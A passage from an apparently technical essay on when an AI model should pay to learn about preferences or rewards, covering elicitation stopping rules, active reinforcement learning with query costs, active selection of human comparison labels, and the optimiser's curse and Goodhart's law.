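If the stakes are ten times as high, the best number of answers rises only to 316, about three times as many. The assistant spends more in total but a smaller fraction of the stakes, 0.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This is because one more answer reduces the expected loss by about C(k − 1)/(2n²), so an answer after 300 others is worth about a ninth of one after 100. London and Mohseni's stopping theorem assumes that gains shrink, and here they shrink because of the arithmetic of sampling.

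The assistant needs only a rough estimate of the stakes. Misjudging C by a factor of four changes n by a factor of two, so the assistant would ask for 50 or 200 answers instead of 100. The total of loss and cost would then be 2.5 instead of 2, an increase of a quarter.

The assistant's existing knowledge counts towards n. If its experience with similar clients is worth 60 answers, it should buy about 40 more. If C were 36 or less, the formula would give at most 60 answers, so the assistant should divide the budget without asking anything. The formula applies only to dividing a single budget once. An agent that acts repeatedly and must spend resources each time it observes its reward has more to consider.

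### Rare goods and bad luck

Observed proportions are risky estimates when a good has a small share. If the client's weights put only 1 per cent on travel insurance, there is a 37 per cent chance that she never names it in 100 answers. The assistant would then spend nothing on it, and the loss would be infinite. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, describe the usual remedy of adding one, or a fraction of one, to the count for every good. If the assistant adds one to each count, its expected loss never exceeds C(k − 1)/n, whatever the true shares are. This bound is twice the large-sample figure, so an assistant that relies on it should minimise the bound plus the cost of asking, which means asking for 141 answers instead of 100.

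The formula also gives only the average loss, and a particular client may lose more. Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a result on how the loss varies from sample to sample when n is large. For three goods with C = 100, it implies that after 100 answers there is about a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 3, although the average is 1. To be 95 per cent sure of losing less than 1, the assistant would need about 300 answers. Someone planning a holiday can accept the average, but someone dividing a hospital's budget may want the stronger assurance and should then answer the extra questions.

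Asking more often doesn't correct a biased source. Suppose the client overstates excursions and food because she thinks they are what holidays are for, and her answers settle at 40, 36 and 24 per cent when her true shares are 50, 30 and 20. The loss never falls below 2, however many answers the assistant buys. The assistant would do better to spend part of the money on another kind of evidence, such as her old receipts.

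### How decision-support systems choose questions and stop

Unlike dividing a budget, most decisions require an agent to pick one option from a list, and many answers to its questions would leave its choice unchanged. Researchers in preference elicitation study how a program should question a person before it makes a recommendation. The standard way to choose a question is by the expected value of the information in its answer. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* notes that this value can also determine when to stop, since a question isn't worth asking if the burden of asking it outweighs its value.

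Chajewska and colleagues use the value to choose questions but use a different rule to decide when to stop. After each answer, their program draws many utility functions that the patient might have, given what she has said so far. For each one, it works out the best testing strategy and compares it with the strategy it would currently recommend. The recommended strategy's average shortfall is the expected loss, and the program stops when this falls below a threshold set in advance. The expected loss is the same quantity as Turner's value of reward information, the gain from learning the whole utility function at once.

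They tested the program on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis, estimating the prior from four fifths of the women and simulating the questioning of the rest. The model had 108 possible outcomes, so a full interview would have been very long. With a looser threshold, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and with a tighter one it needed 5.9 to 9.0. No woman needed more than 16. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the average loss was at most 0.04 under the looser threshold and 0.015 under the tighter one.

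Some recommendations were much worse than these averages. The worst loss was 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the tighter one, so asking a few more questions helped patients with unusual preferences far more than it helped the typical patient. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it was more likely to ask too many questions than too few. But 51 women are a small sample, and a prior based on them could lead to poor recommendations at a clinic whose patients are different.

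A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the burden of answering a question. Further questions can at best remove the expected loss, so an agent can safely stop once that loss is smaller than the burden of one more question. A clinic therefore has to know how much its questions burden the patient to set a sensible threshold. Chajewska and colleagues suggest adding this burden to the calculation and note that it varies. For example, a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier to answer than one that returns to an outcome discussed earlier.

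Some recent systems decide when to stop asking questions by the amount of information they expect to gain, rather than by its value to the decision. *VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting language models to a user's values, scores each unasked survey question by how much its answer would help predict the user's other responses. It stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the best score at the start. This adapts the number of questions to the user, but the rule doesn't account for the stakes of the decision or the burden of each question, so it would stop at the same point whether the answers were used to choose a film or a medical treatment.

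*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that weigh the expected gain in utility from a question against the effort it demands of the user. It compares this method with rules such as asking whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed level. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules, and up to 1.36 utility points better when questions demanded a lot of effort. A confidence level has to be tuned again for each task because the same doubt can be harmless in one and serious in another.

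The user can also decide when to stop. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) describes someone escaping a Wisconsin winter who wants a warm place with good diving, a short journey and a low price. These easily stated wishes rule out many trips before the traveller has to say how many hours of flying good diving is worth. The program drops any trip that does worse than another on every count, asks about a trade-off only if too many trips remain, and stops when the traveller is content to choose from those left.

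The elimination step is valid if the client's utility is a weighted sum of attribute scores, but it can go wrong otherwise. Suppose diving is worthless to her in the cold and warmth is worthless without diving, so a trip's utility is its warmth score multiplied by its diving score. One trip has an even chance of perfect warmth with no diving or perfect diving in the cold. It averages 1/2 on each attribute, but its expected utility is 0. A second trip, adapted from an example of Ha and Haddawy, has a quarter chance of each of these outcomes and a half chance of scoring 1/3 on both attributes. It averages only 5/12 on each attribute, but its expected utility is 1/18. The program would drop the second trip, even though it is better, without asking the client any questions.

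### Why looking one question ahead fails

A safe option is worth 10 to the client. An adventurous trip is worth 16 if she likes both sailing and camping, and 0 otherwise. She has an independent one-half chance of liking each, so the trip has an expected value of 4 and the assistant should book the safe option.

Suppose the assistant asks only about sailing. If she says no, the trip is worth 0. If she says yes, it is worth 8 on average, which is still less than the safe option's 10. The assistant books the safe option either way, so the question is worth nothing. The same is true of asking only about camping. If the assistant asks both questions, one time in four she likes both activities, and it books a trip worth 16. Otherwise it books the safe option. Its average result is 11.5 instead of 10, so asking both questions is worth 1.5.

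If the assistant asks about sailing first, it needs to ask about camping only if she says yes, which happens half the time. It therefore asks 1.5 questions on average, and asking is worthwhile when each question costs less than 1. If it had to ask both questions at once, for instance in a single form, asking would be worthwhile only if each question cost less than 0.75.

An assistant that looks only one question ahead never starts asking, even if each question subtracts just 0.01 from the payoff. Once the client says yes to sailing, however, the question about camping is worth 3, because the assistant has an even chance of moving from 10 to 16. If each question subtracts 2, the assistant should not start asking, but if the client happens to mention that she loves sailing, it should ask about camping.

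Stakes have a different effect here than in the budget example. Higher stakes can make it worthwhile to start asking questions, but they don't increase the number asked after that. If every utility is ten times as large, asking is worthwhile up to a price of 10 instead of 1, but the assistant still asks 1.5 questions on average. The square-root rule depends on a choice that can shift slightly with every answer, so it is a poor guide when there are only a few separate options.

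The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why the first bit of information may be worth nothing. When an agent has a finite number of options, each worthwhile option is best over a range of beliefs. If the agent's belief is well inside such a range, a small change in it won't change the agent's choice. The weak samples that were worthless alone but valuable in pairs are another example of this.

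The pattern also affects how an agent should spread its questions. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study an agent with a limited budget for measuring several alternatives before it picks one. When many alternatives look identical at first, the agent often does better to ignore some of them than to measure all of them equally. An assistant with ten questions and ten similar hotels may do better to ask several questions about each of a few hotels than to ask one about each of the ten.

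Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, builds the whole sequence of questions into the decision. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the true state of things. In Boutilier's version the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step the agent either asks a question, pays its cost and updates its beliefs, or makes a recommendation, which ends the process. The value of a belief is the larger of two figures:

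- the expected utility of the best recommendation under that belief
- for the best question, the average value of the beliefs that could follow its answer, less the cost of asking

The value of a question is defined recursively, so it includes the value of any questions the agent could ask later. The agent stops asking when making a recommendation is worth more than any question, so it needs no separate threshold.

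Boutilier's example has seven outcomes and seven decisions. Six of the outcomes form a ring, and the user strongly likes two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. The seventh outcome is safe and worth about 0.75. Six of the decisions each give an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, and the seventh guarantees the safe outcome. A risky decision that matches the right pair is worth about 0.95. If the system learns that the user likes one particular outcome, the value of the best risky decision rises only to about 0.73, because the other liked outcome could be on either side. A system that looks one question ahead therefore asks nothing and recommends the safe outcome. Finding the right pair takes fewer than three well-chosen questions on average. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, so the questions reduce the total by about 0.05 but improve the decision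 by 0.20, if the user makes no mistakes.

Chajewska's loss threshold partly protects against this failure. In the sailing and camping example the expected loss is 1.5, so a program with a threshold of 1 would not stop at once. But it would rate both questions at zero, the same as a question about the client's favourite colour. The threshold can also make the program ask for too long. If each question lowers utility by 1.2, the program should book the safe option immediately, even though the expected loss is greater than 1.2.

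How much the failure matters depends on the questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) examines a game of Twenty Questions about animals, simulated with the language model GPT-5. Choosing the first question for its immediate information left the fewest candidates after one question, but an average of 28.0 after two, compared with 25.8 when the first question was chosen to do best over two. After three questions, the immediate choice left 20.3 candidates, and a first question chosen to do best over three left 18.0. Looking ahead therefore left about a tenth fewer candidates, which is a modest gain. The experiment did not measure the quality of any decision.

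*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) finds even less to gain. Its system asks a new user up to five questions when 15 criteria might matter, and the results of five strategies for choosing the questions differed by at most 0.04. The paper attributes this to the system having learned how preferences go together, so that one answer also informs it about criteria it hasn't asked about. In the sailing example, if everyone who likes sailing also likes camping, one question is enough to decide and is worth 3 by itself. A single answer becomes useful once a yes about sailing raises the probability of liking camping above 62.5 per cent, because the trip is then worth more than 10. One-step questioning is riskiest when preferences are unrelated and an option is good only if several of them hold. The paper expects look-ahead to matter more when fewer questions are allowed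 or the model of preferences is weaker.

### Deciding without a prior

All these calculations need probabilities for what the person might want. Wang and Boutilier judge decisions without them in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. Their system is given only limits on the user's utilities, such as that an outcome is worth between 0.3 and 0.8. The regret of a decision is how much worse it is than the best decision under the user's true utility function. The system finds the largest regret each decision could have within the limits, and recommends the decision for which this is smallest.

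Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option worth 10 and an unfamiliar one worth anything from 4 to 20. The safe option could be as much as 10 worse than the alternative, and the unfamiliar one at most 6 worse, so minimax regret favours the unfamiliar option. An agent that looked only at the worst possible value would compare 10 with 4 and choose the safe option. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the same contrast for agents that act over many steps with a partly specified reward function. They ask the user whether the reward for an action in a given situation is at least some amount, and each answer narrows the range of possible rewards. If a policy's largest possible regret is 6, no other policy can beat it by more than 6 in expected value under any of the remaining reward functions. They find that the agent can often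 reach a good or optimal policy while most of the reward function is still imprecise.

A system of this kind can stop when the largest regret is small enough, or when the expected reduction in regret no longer justifies asking another question. An extremely cautious way to choose questions is to pick the one whose least helpful answer would reduce the regret most. When Wang and Boutilier tried this in simulated auctions for three goods, it stalled after at most five questions, because every remaining question had a possible answer that would have brought no improvement. Weighing the possible answers by rough probabilities worked much better. Because those probabilities only guide the choice of questions, the system's guarantee still holds if they are wrong, though it may ask more questions than necessary. In Chajewska's method, a wrong prior can lead the program to recommend a wrong option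 that it rates as nearly optimal.

Guaranteeing low regret takes more questions than achieving it, because the worst-case regret is usually much higher than the real regret. In the same auctions, the real regret of the recommended decision fell below 0.1 within 5 questions, but the system needed about 20 to guarantee that level. A program that waits for the guarantee would therefore have asked about 15 questions after its recommendation was, on average, good enough.

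The sailing and camping example has the same bias. At first the safe option has the smaller worst-case regret, 6. A no about sailing would reduce this to 0 and a yes would leave it at 6, so the question reduces worst-case regret by 3 on average. If each question has a price of 2, a program that compares this reduction with the price would ask about sailing and, after a yes, about camping too. It would spend 3 on average for answers worth 1.5. Minimax regret can therefore keep asking where one-step value of information would stop, but it may spend more on the answers than they are worth. That may be acceptable when nobody has a trustworthy prior and a bad recommendation would do serious harm, as in a new clinic with no records of its patients' preferences. An assistant with thousands of past clients on file has little reason to accept it.

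## What if every look at the reward costs something?

In the examples so far, the agent asked its questions and then made one decision. Many agents act repeatedly and can learn how well they did only by spending resources to find out. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two treatments that are cheap to give, but having doctors evaluate whether one worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments looks tiny, and someone has to decide whether to keep paying for evaluations.

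*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) defines the general problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward that it sees after each action. In active reinforcement learning, it still earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it pays a query cost c. Its objective is the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus the total query costs. Unseen rewards count because they still happen, just as patients recover or fail to recover whether or not a doctor checks. The agent therefore can't raise its total by declining to look at bad results.

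### Query first, then stop

The simplest case is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of n rounds, the agent chooses one of the same few options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know. In the trial, the arms are the treatments and the rounds are the patients.

The best plan is to query in every round up to some point and then never again. Suppose the agent skips a query because it isn't worth c. In the next round it knows only what it knew before, and it has one fewer round in which to use anything it might learn. A query is therefore worth no more than it was, and the agent should skip it again. This argument assumes that the averages never change, so a clinic whose patients change over the years would have reason to start checking again.

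Regret here is the total reward the agent loses compared with choosing the best arm every time and making no queries. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret grows as n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit problem, but as n^(2/3) with a query cost. A rough calculation gives the ordinary rate. If two arms differ by Δ on average, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, it loses at most Δ per observation, from trying the worse arm, so it loses about 1/Δ in total before it can tell them apart. If it never tells them apart, it loses up to nΔ. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, where the regret is about √n.

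Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. Each observation has the same query cost c however small Δ is, so the total query cost is about c/Δ². Playing the worse arm in all n rounds would instead lose nΔ. The two losses are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which gives a worst-case regret of about c^(1/3) n^(2/3). If c is 1 and there are a million rounds, that is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 without a query cost.

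The number of queries in this worst case grows as (n/c)^(2/3), so ten times as many rounds require about 4.6 times as many queries. For the holiday budget, ten times the stakes required only about three times as many answers. The loss from a slightly wrong budget is proportional to the square of the error, while a wrong arm loses the whole gap in every round.

### Why the usual methods never query

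Many reinforcement learning programs explore optimistically, assuming each uncertain option is as good as it could plausibly be and choosing the one that looks best. Others use Thompson sampling, which draws one set of average rewards at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Both work in ordinary problems because the agent sees the reward after each choice and corrects its estimate. But both choose as if the rewards were known, and an agent that knows its rewards has no reason to accept a penalty for observing them. As Schulze and Evans point out, these agents never query the reward, so they never learn anything.

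An agent that learns the value of each action from experience fails for a different reason. Giving a treatment and evaluating it always brings exactly c less than giving it without evaluating it, so the agent learns to stop evaluating. This kind of learning can work in the related problem described in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), where the agent pays to see its situation but receives its reward whether or not it looks.

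Looking one query ahead fails here as it did with sailing and camping, because one more patient rarely changes which treatment looks better. An exact solution exists for yes-or-no rewards, but with K treatments and n patients the agent has to consider on the order of n^(2K) states of belief, which is about a trillion for two treatments and 1,000 patients.

### The price of changing one's mind

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that could bring the second-best arm level with the best one. It pays for a query only if

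c·m < α × (expected loss from committing to the best-looking arm now),

where the loss covers all remaining rounds and α is a constant that the designer tunes. For yes-or-no rewards they use

m = 2((T + 1)Δ)²,

rounded up to a whole number of at least 1. Here T is the number of times the agent has observed the second-best arm, and Δ is the gap between the two estimated averages.

Suppose doctors have evaluated 100 patients on each treatment, and 60 per cent recovered on one and 58 per cent on the other. Then m = 2 × (101 × 0.02)² ≈ 8.2, which rounds up to 9, so changing the agent's mind would cost about £45,000. The treatment that looks better may be worse, and by a standard normal approximation, committing to it now loses an average of 0.019 recoveries per patient. If a recovery is worth £10,000, that is about £190 per patient. With α = 1 and 1,000 patients still to treat, the expected loss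 is £190,000, so the agent should keep paying for evaluations, but with 200 patients left it should stop, because the expected loss of £38,000 is less than the £45,000 cost.

Suppose the gap is still two percentage points after 400 evaluations of each treatment. Then m rises to 129, at a cost of £645,000, while the expected loss falls to about £61 per patient. The agent should stop unless more than 10,000 patients remain. So whether a tiny difference justifies more evaluations depends on how many patients will benefit as well as on the size of the difference.

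The rule compares the query cost with everything the agent might lose, although the evidence may well confirm the present ranking. The constant α has to compensate for this. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better when the query cost changed. Some alternatives ignore the query cost, and they sometimes did badly.

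### Which states deserve a query?

In most tasks the agent passes through many situations, or states, and can decide where to query as well as how often. Krueger and colleagues set the number of queries for an action a in a state s by

N(s, a) = k·E·V/c,

where E is the number of episodes (complete runs of the task) that remain, k is a constant for the agent's eagerness, and V is how much more the agent would earn per episode if it knew this reward. If V is 0.02, 1,000 episodes remain and c is 4, the agent should query five times when k is 1. Those queries cost 20 in total, which is all that perfect knowledge of the reward could be worth, so a k of 1 leaves no profit from learning. A value well below 1 seems more sensible.

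One way to estimate V is to compare an agent that knows every reward except the one in question with an agent that knows them all. In the sailing and camping example, this gives each question a value of 1.5, while a one-step estimate gives zero.

Some states have a V of exactly zero because every plan passes through them. The opening position in chess, for example, occurs once per game whatever the player does. Its reward adds the same amount to every plan, so learning it can't change which plan is best. Similarly, if all of a client's possible itineraries begin with the same flight, the assistant gains nothing by asking her what she thought of it, though her opinion can matter if one itinerary begins with a train instead.

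Krueger and colleagues tested this in an environment they call "long-Y", a corridor that ends in a fork, with a length of ten. Only the two states at the tips of the fork are worth a query. Over 4,096 episodes, the rules based on V did better there than rules that allowed every state the same number of queries. In a second environment, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, the V-based rules earned more reward, but their query costs were so high that they finished behind the equal-query rules. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a k smaller than the 1 they used might have helped. With a query cost of 10 in the chain, never querying did remarkably well. They call the work preliminary and warn against reading these results as a rigorous test.

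When there are many states, the agent may also have a reason to delay its queries. It can see where its actions lead without querying, so it may do best to explore first, find out which states it can avoid, and only then query rewards. The query-first argument doesn't rule this out, because an agent that skips a query in this setting may still learn something.

### Planning queries by simulation

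Schulze and Evans look for better plans with BAMCP++, a program that simulates possible futures. It treats the agent's beliefs as part of the agent's situation, so a query moves the agent to a new situation in which it knows more. At each step, the program draws possible worlds from those beliefs and simulates what happens in each. It stores the average results in a tree, where every action appears once with a query and once without. As the number of simulations grows, the program's choices approach the best ones given the agent's beliefs.

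An earlier program of this type, BAMCP, rarely queried because its simulated agent made little use of what it had learned once it passed the edge of the search tree. Even after a query showed which arm was better, the agent was as likely as before to choose the other one, so the query looked like a pure loss. BAMCP++ trains a simple learner inside each simulation on what the simulated queries reveal, and the learner then acts on that information.

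With two arms that give a reward 20 and 80 per cent of the time and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible result when there were more than 15 rounds. The earlier program did little better than choosing at random. With 12 rounds a query is still worth making, but BAMCP++ missed this because the query is worthwhile only if nearly every later choice is right, and few of the simulated futures go that well.

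On 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned an average of 60.2 after query costs. A rule that queries each action the first N times earned 55.7, and a simplified mind-changing rule earned 48.5. BAMCP++ also did best on corridors with forks when there were 30 episodes. With 50 episodes, the first-N rule did best on every corridor, earning 42.9 on the hardest one while BAMCP++ earned 32.9. Longer tasks have far more possible futures, and BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations to cover them. The first-N rule wastes queries, but in longer tasks it has more episodes to make up for them. Schulze and Evans add that the first-N rule suited these tasks because all the rewards were about equally noisy. When some rewards are much noisier than others, a fixed N gives too many queries to some actions and too few to others.

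### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

An agent often has to do more than accept a penalty to see its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes rewards that become visible only when the agent presses a button, carries a special item or works in an area with sensors. Researchers call this setting a monitored Markov decision process, and since 2024 they have used it to extend active reinforcement learning.

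*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away. It sees the coins' rewards only after it presses a button, and it loses some reward while monitoring is on. An optimistic agent assumes the coins could be equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the reward, so it never corrects the assumption. To find the best plan, it first has to press the button, which looks like a mistake by its current measure.

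*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if no action ever reveals the reward. Observations can also be plentiful but uninformative. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a player, such as a ranger facing a poacher, that infers the other player's reward from its responses. The paper proves that in some games, watching the responses to one fixed patrol can leave the ranger with a poor plan, however long the ranger watches. The ranger has to vary the patrol to learn what the poacher wants.

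### Which human comparisons are worth buying?

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of two answers. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and expert judgements are expensive. Developers usually fix a labelling budget and choose which labels to buy, instead of subtracting each label's price from a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that they can also choose whom to ask, because some annotators' answers are more informative. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective buying to another kind of label, during training on tasks with verifiable answers.

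The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on human choices simulated by a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the program generates 16 answers, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The program then requests a label for the pair on which the networks disagree most. When a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the program favoured comparing "positive" with "Neutral" over comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would reveal almost nothing.

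With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. But choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. The conventional method collects all its comparisons from the original model before training, while the new one updates the model after every 64 comparisons. Continual updating with randomly chosen pairs did much better than the conventional method, and selecting the pairs improved on that. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond their data.

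In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) offer an alternative to disagreement as a guide. They argue that a program should request labels for pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose it estimates that one answer beats another by 3 points, give or take 2, and that in a second pair the difference is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less certain, but its winner is clear. Either answer could win the second pair, so their program would query that one.

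They compare this with a standard rule that queries the least certain pair, in a case where d pairs are unrelated and all but one have a clear winner. If the two options in the last pair differ by only ε, the standard rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels and theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. On a public dataset of human preferences, reward models trained with their method predicted people's choices better than those trained with random selection or four other rules. When they used these models to pick the best of eight answers, the results still favoured their method, but some confidence intervals included zero.

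Zhao and Jun aim to get the winner of every pair right, however close the pair is. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to one pair where a wrong choice loses only 0.1. As with the patients in the prenatal testing study, mistakes near a tie do little harm. An agent that wants good decisions rather than a perfect ranking could leave many such pairs unresolved.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) give nearly the opposite advice in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers from 30 language models and used another model to judge them. Their two new rules choose pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a language model trained directly on the comparisons and for a separate reward model.

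| How the pairs were chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two older rules that seek the best answers | 0.016 to 0.023 | 0.224 to 0.230 |
| Two new rules that seek large gaps | 0.120 to 0.127 | 0.312 to 0.339 |
| Small model against large model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The older rules did worse than random selection because they tend to pair two strong answers, and there is little to learn from comparing them. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full random set, a much smaller reduction.

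The last row of the table helps to explain the difference. The method there always pairs an answer from a small model with one from a large model of the same family, and assumes that the large model's answer is better. The language model improved most under this rule, although nobody had judged any of the pairs. Pairs with an obvious winner seem to be good training examples, but a label that the program could have predicted adds little to its knowledge of what people want. The reward-model column is the relevant one for refining a measure of success, and it shows a modest gain over random selection.

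Other experiments found no overall gain. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to seven billion parameters on comparisons between the models' own answers. Their active method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest apparent gap in quality. Models trained this way won no more often than models trained on randomly selected pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The active method helped mainly where training was unstable. On one small model, some runs with random selection collapsed, so general ability fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, while the active method lost almost nothing.

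Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already informative enough for a random sample to work well. The pool of answers may also explain why their result differs from that of Melikidze and colleagues, whose 30 models gave the selection rule a much wider range of quality to choose from. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and larger models may behave differently.

The choice of rule matters in robotics-style control tasks as well. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five methods of estimating uncertainty on 12 tasks, allowing each method 60 comparisons per task. Only one selection rule, which picks the comparison expected to reveal most about the reward model, did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. The preference labels in these tests were simulated. When the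 labels came from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed, none of the methods predicted the choices well.

Zhou and Biyik also trained agents on the reward models that each method had learned. The reward models differed in how well they predicted preferences, but on these tasks the agents performed about equally well, and close to the level of agents trained on the true reward.

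## Does optimising harder make a better measure more valuable?

In the robotics-style tests, reward models of differing accuracy produced agents that did about equally well, so a more accurate model would have helped little. This may not hold for an agent that searches harder. An assistant that compares three itineraries will seldom encounter a badly wrong score, but if it compares three thousand, it will probably encounter several, and the itineraries with those scores will tend to be near the top of its list.

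### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the true values of itineraries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The assistant sees only a score, which is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 10 itineraries, the highest score averages 2.18, but the true value of the itinerary with that score averages only 1.09. An itinerary is more likely to score highest if its error is positive, so the highest score is usually too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this "optimizer's curse" in 2006, and traces it to Jensen's inequality, the fact about maxima and averages that also underlies Good's theorem.

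If the error has standard deviation s, the winner's expected true value is

m_n / √(1 + s²),

where m_n is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. Halving s from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected true value from 1.09 to 1.38 when the assistant picks from 10 itineraries, and from 1.77 to 2.24 when it picks from 100. The same refinement is therefore worth 0.29 with 10 itineraries, 0.47 with 100 and 0.61 with 1,000. Harder search makes it more valuable, but slowly, because m_n grows only about as fast as √(2 log n).

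An inflated score and a poor choice are separate problems, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out for randomised experiments. An assistant that knows how large its errors usually are can correct the inflation by shrinking every score towards the average. In the simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), this correction removed the bias completely when the prior was right. But if all the errors have standard deviation 1, the assistant should halve every score, which doesn't change the ranking. It therefore books the same trip, which is still worth 0.45 less, on average, than the best of the 10.

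Shrinking changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. An itinerary that scores 3 with an error of 1 has an expected value of 1.5. One that scores 2 with an error of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6, so it is the better choice.

### When a few errors are enormous

A wider search always raises the expected true value when errors are normally distributed, but it can lower that value when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the scores are exact, except that one itinerary in 100 triggers a bug that adds a huge bonus. The bonuses vary widely in size and are unrelated to true value. If any itinerary on the list has the bug, the assistant picks the one with the largest bonus, and its true value averages 0. The table gives the expected true value of the assistant's choice.

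| Itineraries compared | Normal error, s = 1 | Normal error, s = 0.5 | Bug in 1 of 100 | Bug in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 0.92 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.90 | 0.00 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 3.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Making the bug ten times rarer is worth 0.13 with 10 itineraries and 1.35 with 100, but nothing with 10,000, because with that many the better measure is almost certain to fail too. So optimising harder makes a refinement more valuable only until the refined measure also fails. The form of the refinement also matters. Halving every bonus would achieve nothing, because an itinerary with half of a huge bonus would still score highest.

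Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work on when the law applies. The results hold for particular families of distributions, and they suggest that the answer depends on whether the true values or the measure's errors have heavier tails. If the true values do, a very high score still indicates a high true value. If the errors do, the link between score and true value weakens among the top-scoring options or even reverses, and further optimisation then does harm.

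Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on a true objective that nobody can write down. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their premise is convincing if a designer has only the proxy. But a designer who can also check some of the chosen options by a slower, independent method can watch for the point where true quality levels off, provided any harm done by then is reversible.

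An agent can doubt its measure and still maximise it. The blog post *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its proxy and thinks every possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel on average, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it were exact. It would act differently only if it knew something about which direction the errors tend to go. In the post's example, a factory gets credit for straight pieces of metal when its owner wants nails, and everyone can foresee that maximising this measure would be worse than leaving the factory alone. An agent that takes this into account no longer simply maximises the proxy. One commenter replies that it may find a different extreme policy that this knowledge doesn't rule out.

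More specific knowledge can help a great deal. In the itinerary example, true values almost never exceed 6, so an assistant that knew about the bug could discard any score above 6. That would restore almost all the benefit of searching 1,000 itineraries without making any score more accurate.

### Proxies that leave something out

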